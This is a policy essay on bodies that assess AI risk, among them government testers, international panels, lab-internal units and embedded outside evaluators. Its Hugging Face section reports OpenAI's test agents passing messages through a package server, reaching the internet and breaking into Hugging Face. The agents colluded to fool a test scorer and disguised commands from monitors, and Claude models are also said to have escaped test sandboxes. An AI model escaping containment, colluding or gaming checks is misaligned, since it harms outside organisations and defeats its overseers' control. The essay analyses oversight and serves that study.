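The Pentagon committee's report is due 12 days before the Force's term ends, and the two bodies' reports may seem to confirm each other. Michael's post gives him a seat on the committee and a leading role in the Force. Hegseth belongs to the Force and runs the department where all the committee's named members serve. If both reports conclude that the United States should speed up its use of AI, Congress should not treat them as independent opinions.

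The Force has already led other organisations to act. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes how the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate AI cases and be its main contact with the Force. AI companies have met government officials to discuss how to carry out their voluntary accord with the White House, and have set dates for their own internal checks, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). These steps resulted from coordination and came before the Force had assessed anything, so they show that its leaders have authority but not yet that they use evidence well.

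Kupor wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims itself. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies", he said in an interview, MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify the results. To do that, the government needs people who can test a model, and it already has a small group of them in the Commerce Department.

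### America's testing centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it has since taken its current name. It tests the capabilities and safety of advanced models, especially where they might help someone attack computer networks or make weapons. Companies give it access voluntarily.

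Some of the centre's work comes close to net assessment. In 2025 it compared American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found the Chinese models weaker and less secure. A president deciding whether to tighten export controls on chips would want to know this, but also how quickly the gap was closing and how China would respond, which tests of existing models cannot show. The finding also suited the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, so it would be more convincing if someone outside the department repeated the tests and got the same result.

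Even tests of existing models can miss a lot. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct may pass an agent that made a serious mistake along the way, such as using data it had no permission to open. To catch such mistakes, the tester has to read every step the agent took, which is far more work. Kapoor's comments appear in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, a reprint of an Associated Press article.

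The centre has few resources for such work. It gets $10 million a year, half of what the Office of Net Assessment used to spend on research alone and about an eighth of the British institute's budget. If a skilled tester costs $400,000 a year, including salary and computing, $10 million pays for 25 testers and the British budget for about 200. OpenAI, whose models the American centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In Crawford and Sobel's model, both the adviser and the person advised lose when nobody can verify the adviser's reports, so a company that believes its own safety claims gains from an examiner whom others trust. OpenAI may also hope that a stronger federal tester would make state governments less eager to regulate.

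CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported in July that NIST's head, Arvind Raman, would run the centre as acting director. In November it still had no permanent head. Andrew Marshall's 41 years at the Office of Net Assessment were probably too many, but a director who leaves after three months has barely had time to hire anyone, let alone to earn enough trust for a company to hand over an unreleased model. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time to defend an unwelcome finding.

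### Moving closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the technology news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need for the move. The Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, later reported that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

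Supporters say that the centre will become more prominent and may get more money. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Both could happen. The theory of intermediaries suggests comparing the motives of the bypassed official with those of the new one. A reporting line that bypasses the Commerce Department helps if the department had been holding findings back. But Kratsios and Cairncross also make AI policy, so they may have just as much reason to hold back findings that reflect badly on that policy. The President would gain more if the centre's head could also send him findings without their approval.

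Officials who report informally have no rule to cite if somebody tells them to stop. The Office of Net Assessment had one, because the Secretary of Defense gave it direct access in a written directive that anyone in the department could cite. Informal reporting may also leave no record of who received a warning. Israel's dispute over the warnings before the Hamas attack of October 2023 shows how hard it can be to find out afterwards what leaders knew.

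The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began to ask why. Some results should stay secret, since details of how a model helped to break into a network would help attackers. But if officials can choose which results to release, even accurate reports will mislead. Suppose the centre runs 100 tests, 30 of which produce alarming results, and officials release every reassuring result but only half of the alarming ones. The public will see 85 results, 15 of them alarming, and conclude that 18 percent of tests find a problem, when the true figure is 30 percent.

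The centre could prevent much of this distortion by publishing a list of completed tests, with the date and subject of each, even when it kept the results secret. Readers would then see that 15 results were missing and could ask about them. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy institute, argues that the administration is treating the safety of AI models as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and that this pushes aside risks to privacy and civil rights. The list would also show whether the centre had studied those risks.

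### Britain's AI Security Institute

In 2023 the British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Later that year the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests advanced AI and is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

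The early arrangement helped the new body hire specialists and get AI companies to respond to it. Placing the institute permanently in a department gives its staff more security when a prime minister leaves office, as Rishi Sunak, who created the taskforce, did in 2024. But the department wants AI companies to invest in Britain, so its officials have a reason to worry about how a critical finding will affect those companies, much as Commerce Department officials do in Washington.

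The institute has a budget of roughly $80 million, enough to pay for the laborious testing that Kapoor describes. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had examined, although some of the newer safeguards took much longer to defeat. A minister can learn from this that no company could promise its safeguards would stop a determined expert, but that companies that worked on their safeguards could make them considerably stronger. Neither point would be clear from the companies' own announcements.

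Testers can also forecast capabilities by giving successive models the same tasks and measuring how fast performance improves. The institute does this for models' ability to break into computer systems. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, it grows eightfold in two years, but if it doubles every four months, the growth is 64-fold. An evaluator who revises the doubling time from eight months to four therefore needs a way to tell ministers before the next annual report. But the calculation assumes that the trend continues, and it does not show whether defenders will improve as fast as attackers. Answering those questions requires economists, security specialists and people who know how governments behave, as well as testers.

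### When access depends on consent

The British institute cannot force a company to hand over an unreleased model. Companies share models before release voluntarily, and they can limit what the testers see. This arrangement may work better than it appears to, because a company's refusal can also be informative.

Suppose new models' danger scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each company knows its own model's score, and the institute publishes every result. Readers at first assume that an untested model scores 50, the average, so every company with a score below 50 has a reason to invite the testers in. Once readers notice this, they assume that an untested model scores between 50 and 100, or 75 on average, so companies with scores between 50 and 75 also invite the testers. The assumed average then rises to 87.5, and the process repeats until only the most dangerous model goes untested.

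The argument fails if readers do not know which models the institute has tested, or if companies do not know how dangerous their own models are. It also assumes that testing does not burden the company, when a test may delay a release by weeks. Governments can easily reduce the first problem by publishing the names of companies that refuse testing, but the American centre has made it worse by publishing nothing. Even if every company agreed to testing before release, companies could still use untested models internally for months before releasing them.

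Government testers have most clearly influenced small decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described fixing weaknesses in their products after British and American testers reported them. In those cases, the testers had found a specific fault and told the people who could fix it. There appears to be no public case of a prime minister or president changing a law or a large investment because of either body's findings. Such advice is usually confidential, so there may be cases that outsiders do not know about. But a product fault is also easier to act on than a trend. An engineer can repair a fault in a few days and test the product again, while a minister who hears that attacks will become much easier within two years has to decide which hospitals and power companies to protect, and find the money.

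### Panels that serve many governments

International assessments can serve governments that cannot afford their own testing institute or assessment unit, as well as those that can but may want a judgment from outside their own system. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads its writers, and about 30 countries have nominated experts to advise them. The writers have the final say over the content, so governments can object to a passage but not remove it. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The panel is to write a yearly summary of the evidence for governments to discuss.

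A single hostile leader could close the Office of Net Assessment, but not either of these groups. Both also give every reader the same findings, so an official who softened the message for a minister would risk being found out. But neither group works for a particular leader. Both avoid recommending policies, partly because readers in Washington, Beijing and Nairobi would not accept the same ones. A minister can't ask the panel whether to build a data centre, or call its chair when a rival laboratory releases something surprising.

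The groups also have no right to inspect AI companies, and rely largely on published research and on what companies and governments choose to tell them. They can describe several ways AI might develop by 2030, but they can't use the companies' internal records to judge which is becoming more likely.

Some of the evidence in a yearly report will be out of date by the time readers open it. Shorter updates between editions can reduce the delay. The delay matters less for conclusions that change slowly, such as how much electricity data centres need or where experts disagree about the risks.

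It is hard to show that either group has changed a decision, because many governments read the same text alongside other advice. Researchers could look for cases in which a government adopted a policy soon after an edition appeared and cited evidence new to that edition. They would also need to check whether similar governments that ignored the report adopted the policy anyway.

A government with its own small staff could get more out of these reports, because somebody has to work out what they mean for that country's power stations, schools or armed forces.

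## Units inside AI laboratories and outside evaluators with inside access

Unlike government testers, an AI laboratory's own employees can watch a new model while it is still training, read the logs of what it does and talk to the people who built it. But the chief executive they may have to warn also controls their budget, their jobs and much of what they may publish. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host embedded evaluators, testers who are employed by an outside body but work inside the laboratory with access like that of staff.

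### Staff who study the long term

In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems that might threaten humanity. *OpenAI продовжує трясти*, a Ukrainian news article from 24tv.ua, reports that Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had complained that safety at the company had come second to eye-catching products. John Schulman, a co-founder who left for Anthropic that August, said that lack of support for such research was not his reason for leaving and that OpenAI's leaders were keen to invest in it. They could both be right, because a company can spend generously on safety research and still not let the researchers delay a product. For a unit that advises the chief executive, influence over such decisions matters more than the size of its budget.

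Other former employees may have kept complaints to themselves. Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard exit papers restricted what departing staff could say against the company. OpenAI then dropped the restriction and released former employees from it, except where it was mutual, according to Portfolio's Hungarian-language article *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). The company said it had never taken vested shares from anyone who refused to sign, but employees who fear losing their shares may still keep quiet.

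OpenAI created a mission alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it less than a year and a half later, moving its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A spokesperson described it as a support unit that explained the company's purpose to employees and the public, dev.ua reports. That role is communication rather than assessment, so disbanding the team does not show that OpenAI got rid of an unwelcome adviser.

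The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". In Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, he describes the job as studying how the world will change, which is much closer to long-range assessment. But Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist* notes that OpenAI did not specify the new reporting lines and that it was unclear whether he would lead a team. A futurist with no staff and no guaranteed access to the chief executive would have far less protection than the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had.

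In February 2026 OpenAI published an example of its long-range work, *AI and International Security*, on how AI might change relations between countries. Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues, including Achiam (2026), interviewed senior national security leaders and examined how AI could affect military force, the resources that make a country powerful, and governments' understanding of their rivals.

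In Pruet and colleagues' main example, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030. The next ten years would then bring a century's worth of progress, so by 2040 the science would reach a level otherwise expected around 2130. That is about fifty years after the last of America's planned Columbia-class submarines should retire. A Secretary of Defense could use the example to ask how much of the submarine fleet's value depends on slow progress in detection research. But Pruet and colleagues do not estimate how likely the speed-up is, and they deliberately avoid predictions about timing.

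The missing probabilities matter more in discussions of a race between two countries. The country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but it may attack if it expects its rival to gain a sudden and decisive advantage. Suppose its leaders judge that an attack would bring a loss of 20 units but reliably prevent a loss of 100. Attacking then makes sense only if the chance of the larger loss is above 20 percent. A leader therefore needs at least a rough estimate of that chance, because 5 percent and 40 percent would support opposite policies.

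The paper is more useful as a list of things to measure. Pruet and colleagues propose tracking how much AI output of a given quality a country's computers can produce, and how long a government would need to redirect those computers in an emergency. A net assessment could compare two countries on both measures. OpenAI has a stake in the subject, because it needs enormous amounts of computing power and benefits if governments see computing as a source of national strength. But the paper also warns that a country could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI.

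James Baker, who joined Anthropic in 2026 as "strategist-in-residence", has much more experience of advising a senior leader. He was the last director of the Office of Net Assessment before its closure. Defense One reports that he will lead analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China, but it does not describe his reporting line, his staff or his right to publish.

Baker's subject also touches on a dispute between his employer and the government. In March 2026 the White House designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after its executives refused to provide its tools for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. If Baker concludes that American institutions are adapting badly to AI, some officials will suspect him of taking Anthropic's side. His analysis may be more useful to the company's leaders, who have no such reason to discount it.

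### Second opinions on present models

Anthropic also publishes reports that make its case for how much risk each of its models poses. Its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote a review of the draft of a pilot report in 2025. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report and a draft of the team's review, and let it interview key employees (METR, 2025). Showing the team's draft to an outsider makes it harder for managers to drop an objection quietly, but it may also make the team more guarded in what it writes.

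The arrangement continued in 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and received a revised version on 3 March. For a broader risk report that Anthropic issued in February, METR asked more than two dozen questions and read five nonpublic passages, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

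A careful review takes time even with this help from Anthropic. METR (2026) published its opinion of that report's argument about automated research on 8 May. The argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but Anthropic had announced a newer system, Mythos, in April. Anthropic's next risk report came out in August, and METR published its reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November.

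A review like this helps a leader decide whether the company's case for a current model is sound, but not how long that case will last. For example, an argument that a model is safe because it cannot do a certain kind of research will no longer hold once a later model can. A long-range assessor could estimate when each premise in the approved reports will stop being true, and tell the chief executive which replacement safeguards the company needs to start building now.

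### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had intended to cut them off from the internet and from one another, but they used Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, first to exchange messages and then to reach the internet. OpenAI's August technical report gives enough dates to show how far warnings travelled inside the company.

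| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alarm follows an outage. Responders find that somebody has taken administrator control of Artifactory, and they take it offline |
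| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19–20 July | A further alarm leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI's staff had therefore seen part of the problem 46 days before the agents entered Hugging Face, and responders had found the message board two weeks before. Yet by OpenAI's account, what the responders had established on 27 June had still not reached the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents on 5 and 6 July, and those leaders did not know about the board or what the messages meant.

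OpenAI gives no reason in its account for the on-call staff's advice. They may have had a motive to play the alarm down, like Sobel and Crawford's biased adviser, since stopping a test annoys the colleagues running it. They may also not have realised what they had found. A direct reporting line would have helped if the problem was motive, but if the staff missed the alarm's significance, OpenAI needed somebody who saw all the alarms together.

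Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an analyst initially sees a 5 percent chance that agents are learning to cooperate against the company's controls, and that each of the first three warnings is three times as likely if they are as if they are not. Hearing one warning should raise the analyst's estimate to 14 percent, and hearing all three should raise it to 59 percent if the warnings are independent. Three teams that each heard one warning could therefore reasonably decide that it was probably minor, while a person with all the evidence would have stopped the tests.

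OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Judging the decision of 27 June fairly would require knowing how many similar alarms had proved harmless and how disruptive it was to stop a test. Most of the delay came before anyone recognised the danger. Once OpenAI made the connection, it acted quickly, blocking ExploitGym on 20 July and stopping all use and training of the model mainly responsible by 25 July.

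The company also says that its teams reported regularly to executive leadership after they had identified the scope of the activity. That does not establish whether Sam Altman, the chief executive, or the board's Safety and Security Committee had heard about any of the earlier alarms. If they had, part of OpenAI's problem was how its leaders interpreted warnings. Otherwise, the problem was getting warnings to them, and a unit with its own access to the incident logs might have helped.

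According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that this count comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state and that no court has ruled on the allegations.

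Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it takes the problem seriously, is cooperating with his office, and is the only company being sued over something that every major laboratory has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

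Anthropic has had similar incidents. Its Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A company that discloses more will look worse, as with incident counts, so OpenAI's timeline is not evidence that warnings travel faster at other laboratories.

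The alarms were also relevant to the longer term. An assessment unit that read about the message board in late May could have told the chief executive that agents were starting to cooperate without instructions, that more capable agents would probably do it better, and that the company's plans for the next two years relied on keeping agents apart. The unit could not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face.

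### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers.

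OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back after they questioned how it had assembled the data, and again after they noted that the data were incomplete. They got better records each time. An assessor who states plainly what is missing can sometimes persuade the company to supply it, at least while the public is waiting for the result.

The agreed questions covered what the agents had done. OpenAI excluded the May training incidents, its own investigation and its repair plans, so METR did not examine how staff had handled the early alarms. A board would have needed a different study to learn whether its company's internal reporting worked.

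METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, a small amount compared with the about $71 million in commitments it had raised in the previous six months. The investigators were more worried about access than money. They acknowledge that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A leader who reads such a report should assume that the facts are right and that the tone may be somewhat gentle.

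OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR's private report contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 and paraphrase others. The published report opens with a statement that, apart from the omissions it describes, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers therefore know whether METR objected to the removals, though they still have to trust METR.

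Even complete access to the records would have left some questions open, because agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. There were also far too many records for three people to read, so METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. An assessment unit with a staff of twelve would have the same difficulty. Its charter should give it the right to see records and to check that they are genuine.

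METR's influence on OpenAI's decisions is harder to establish than the quality of its work. OpenAI had stopped the model four days before the investigators first arrived on 29 July, so their work did not prompt that decision, but their findings did inform OpenAI's own report. In a separate exercise that METR described in October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. These weaknesses, much like those government testers have reported, are faults that engineers can repair.

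### What the companies promised, and what they granted

A few years earlier METR had much less access. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in 2023, but then seems to have had no special access for some time, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside evaluators still often got limited access to models, limited information and little time.

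Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in his company. Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

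Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are better for METR than those for its study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which let the company remove anything that was not public. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication, and METR had published its own proposed terms the day before the announcement. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Public bargaining may have helped, though the companies also had their own reasons to look cooperative that month.

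Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but METR's employees are at Anthropic because the company invited them. A bank cannot send its examiners home, and the regulator can order the bank to change its conduct.

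The company also set four conditions for anyone who evaluates its most advanced models. Evaluators need enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to behave well. They also need economic and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Not every partner meets all four. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has narrower access and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes anything.

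Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. A firm that hopes to sell Anthropic's products to its own clients would hurt its own sales by reporting that those products are dangerous.

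OpenAI moved more slowly. On 22 September it published principles for outside assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before anyone made them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four embedded organisations.

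Apollo has published the fullest account of its terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

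| Terms | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| What the company may remove | Anything not public | Information in narrow, agreed categories | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable |
| What evaluators may say about removals | Whether important information is missing | Whether they think the removal was justified | How the removal affects their conclusions |
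| Contact with staff | Staff answered questions | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, with some exceptions | Free contact only with staff whom OpenAI has approved |

Critics say that this is not what Altman promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that they lack the access that employees have. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation.

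OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. That is reasonable for a pilot. But an evaluator would learn from messages between colleagues whether somebody had raised an alarm and been ignored, as may have happened in May and June. Without those messages, the evaluators can study OpenAI's models fairly well but can hardly study its internal reporting.

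The four organisations will mostly examine models that OpenAI has trained or is training. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of trained models. Goodfire will help analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that no model has tried to subvert them during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

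All four claims could be true this winter but false in two years, and the last looks especially likely to become false. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Altman could ask Achiam, as chief futurist, to estimate when OpenAI will no longer be able to detect such reasoning and what the company could do before then. Achiam would need the evaluators' detailed results as well as their published reports to answer.

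OpenAI says that the programme also supports its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in late September. The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It does not specify who will pay the evaluators, what they may see or whom they will report to. A company could satisfy that wording with an auditor who only checks whether staff follow the existing rules.

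The accord also covers a committee of the company's board. This committee may help only modestly, since American banks did not become measurably safer when the law required them to form risk committees, and the accord is not a legal requirement. The committee might help more if the evaluators could write to it directly, because its members could then compare the evaluators' findings with what the chief executive had told them.

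### Employees who talk to evaluators

Outside evaluators with inside access still depend on employees to tell them what is not in the files. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

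OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. According to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. The company generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders cannot check that claim or Korbak's belief that the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

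Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* gives examples of all three criticising AI development in public. That fits the researchers' account, but it also means that OpenAI had tolerated their opinions until then. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that in April 2024 the company had fired two other researchers with ties to its superalignment team for allegedly leaking information. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they will more often break confidentiality rules and more often be in a position to embarrass the company. Either could explain the firings in both cases.

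The three researchers sent a letter to OpenAI's board, its Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that advise the company on safety and its mission. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion, and warned that their dismissal was frightening former colleagues. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. About five weeks later, it announced the four embedded organisations, including METR, so the dismissals did not lead it to break off relations, as Korbak had feared they would.

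The effect on the remaining staff could still be large, whatever the true reason for the dismissals. Suppose 20 employees know about a problem, and each has a 10 percent chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has an 88 percent chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each employee's chance of mentioning it to 2 percent, the evaluator's chance falls to 33 percent. If only three employees know, the evaluator's chance falls from 27 percent to 6 percent, and the most serious problems may well be known to very few people at first.

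A company can reduce this fear by putting in writing what employees may tell an evaluator. Anthropic has done so in general terms, letting staff share information outside the excluded categories with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. OpenAI's list of approved employees could serve a similar purpose, since people on it know they have permission to talk, although Korbak had that permission too.

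## Charters, statutes and proposals compared

Korbak's permission to talk to METR came from the company that later dismissed him. A charter protects a unit better if the principal needs somebody else's agreement to change it. For example, in March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment, which operated under a departmental directive. Eleven weeks later, in May, he cut most of the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office, which was established by an act of Congress, but left the office open.

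### The Pentagon's operational test office

Congress created the Pentagon's weapons-testing office in 1983 because members believed nobody was giving them a clear and independent account of how new weapons performed in realistic conditions, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. The office oversees tests of current weapons rather than making long-range assessments, but its director, like the head of an assessment unit, has to give a Secretary of Defense unwelcome findings about other officials' programmes.

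The current law is the U.S. Code section *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the director at any time, but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director has a right to any department record the director considers necessary, even if the officials who hold it think it irrelevant. The director sends a yearly report to the Secretary and Congress at the same time. If the report contains classified information, Congress must also get an unclassified version. The armed services can add comments in an appendix, but late comments cannot delay the report.

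The director's reporting line is weaker than it used to be. The director once reported to the Secretary "personally" and "without intervening review or approval". The U.S. Code's record of amendments shows that Congress deleted this requirement in 1993. In 1994 it added a milder provision, under which the director "may communicate views" to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary without anyone's approval. The law still keeps the office independent of officials who buy weapons, but it no longer makes the Secretary the director's immediate superior, so another official could in principle supervise the director's work.

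In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth ordered the office to drop all "non-statutory or redundant functions". He limited it to 15 military staff and 30 civilian posts, including no more than one senior executive. He also put the office's senior leaders on leave, ended contractor support within seven days and appointed an acting director from the Navy. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, about 80 percent of the annual cost CBS News reported for the office.

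The law required the office to have "sufficient" staff but set no number, so the Secretary was free to decide that 30 was sufficient. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. It had about three programmes per civilian post before the order and nearly six afterwards, and would have nearly four with 45 posts and an unchanged list.

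GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach the forces with undocumented faults. These staff have an interest in reporting harm from the cuts, and GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. More objectively, ending a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, because the contractor ran the database. A unit's right to see records is therefore of little use without the technical means to open them.

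The law also does not explicitly cover programmes on a fast-track route for buying weapons, a gap unrelated to Hegseth. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026. Staff worried that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid testing requirements. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly cover these programmes, and whether the director has enough authority over staffing.

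The law probably helped the office survive, though the office also had powerful defenders. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would amount to reversing congressional policy, which is easier to argue when the policy is written into law.

### Britain's budget forecasters

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes five-year forecasts of the British economy and public finances twice a year. It had 55 staff in March 2026, according to ABC Money's *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board* (2026). Chancellors of the Exchequer, who run the Treasury, would often prefer more optimistic forecasts, which would let them spend more without breaking their own budget rules. An assessment unit whose forecasts could delay a laboratory's next model would be in much the same position.

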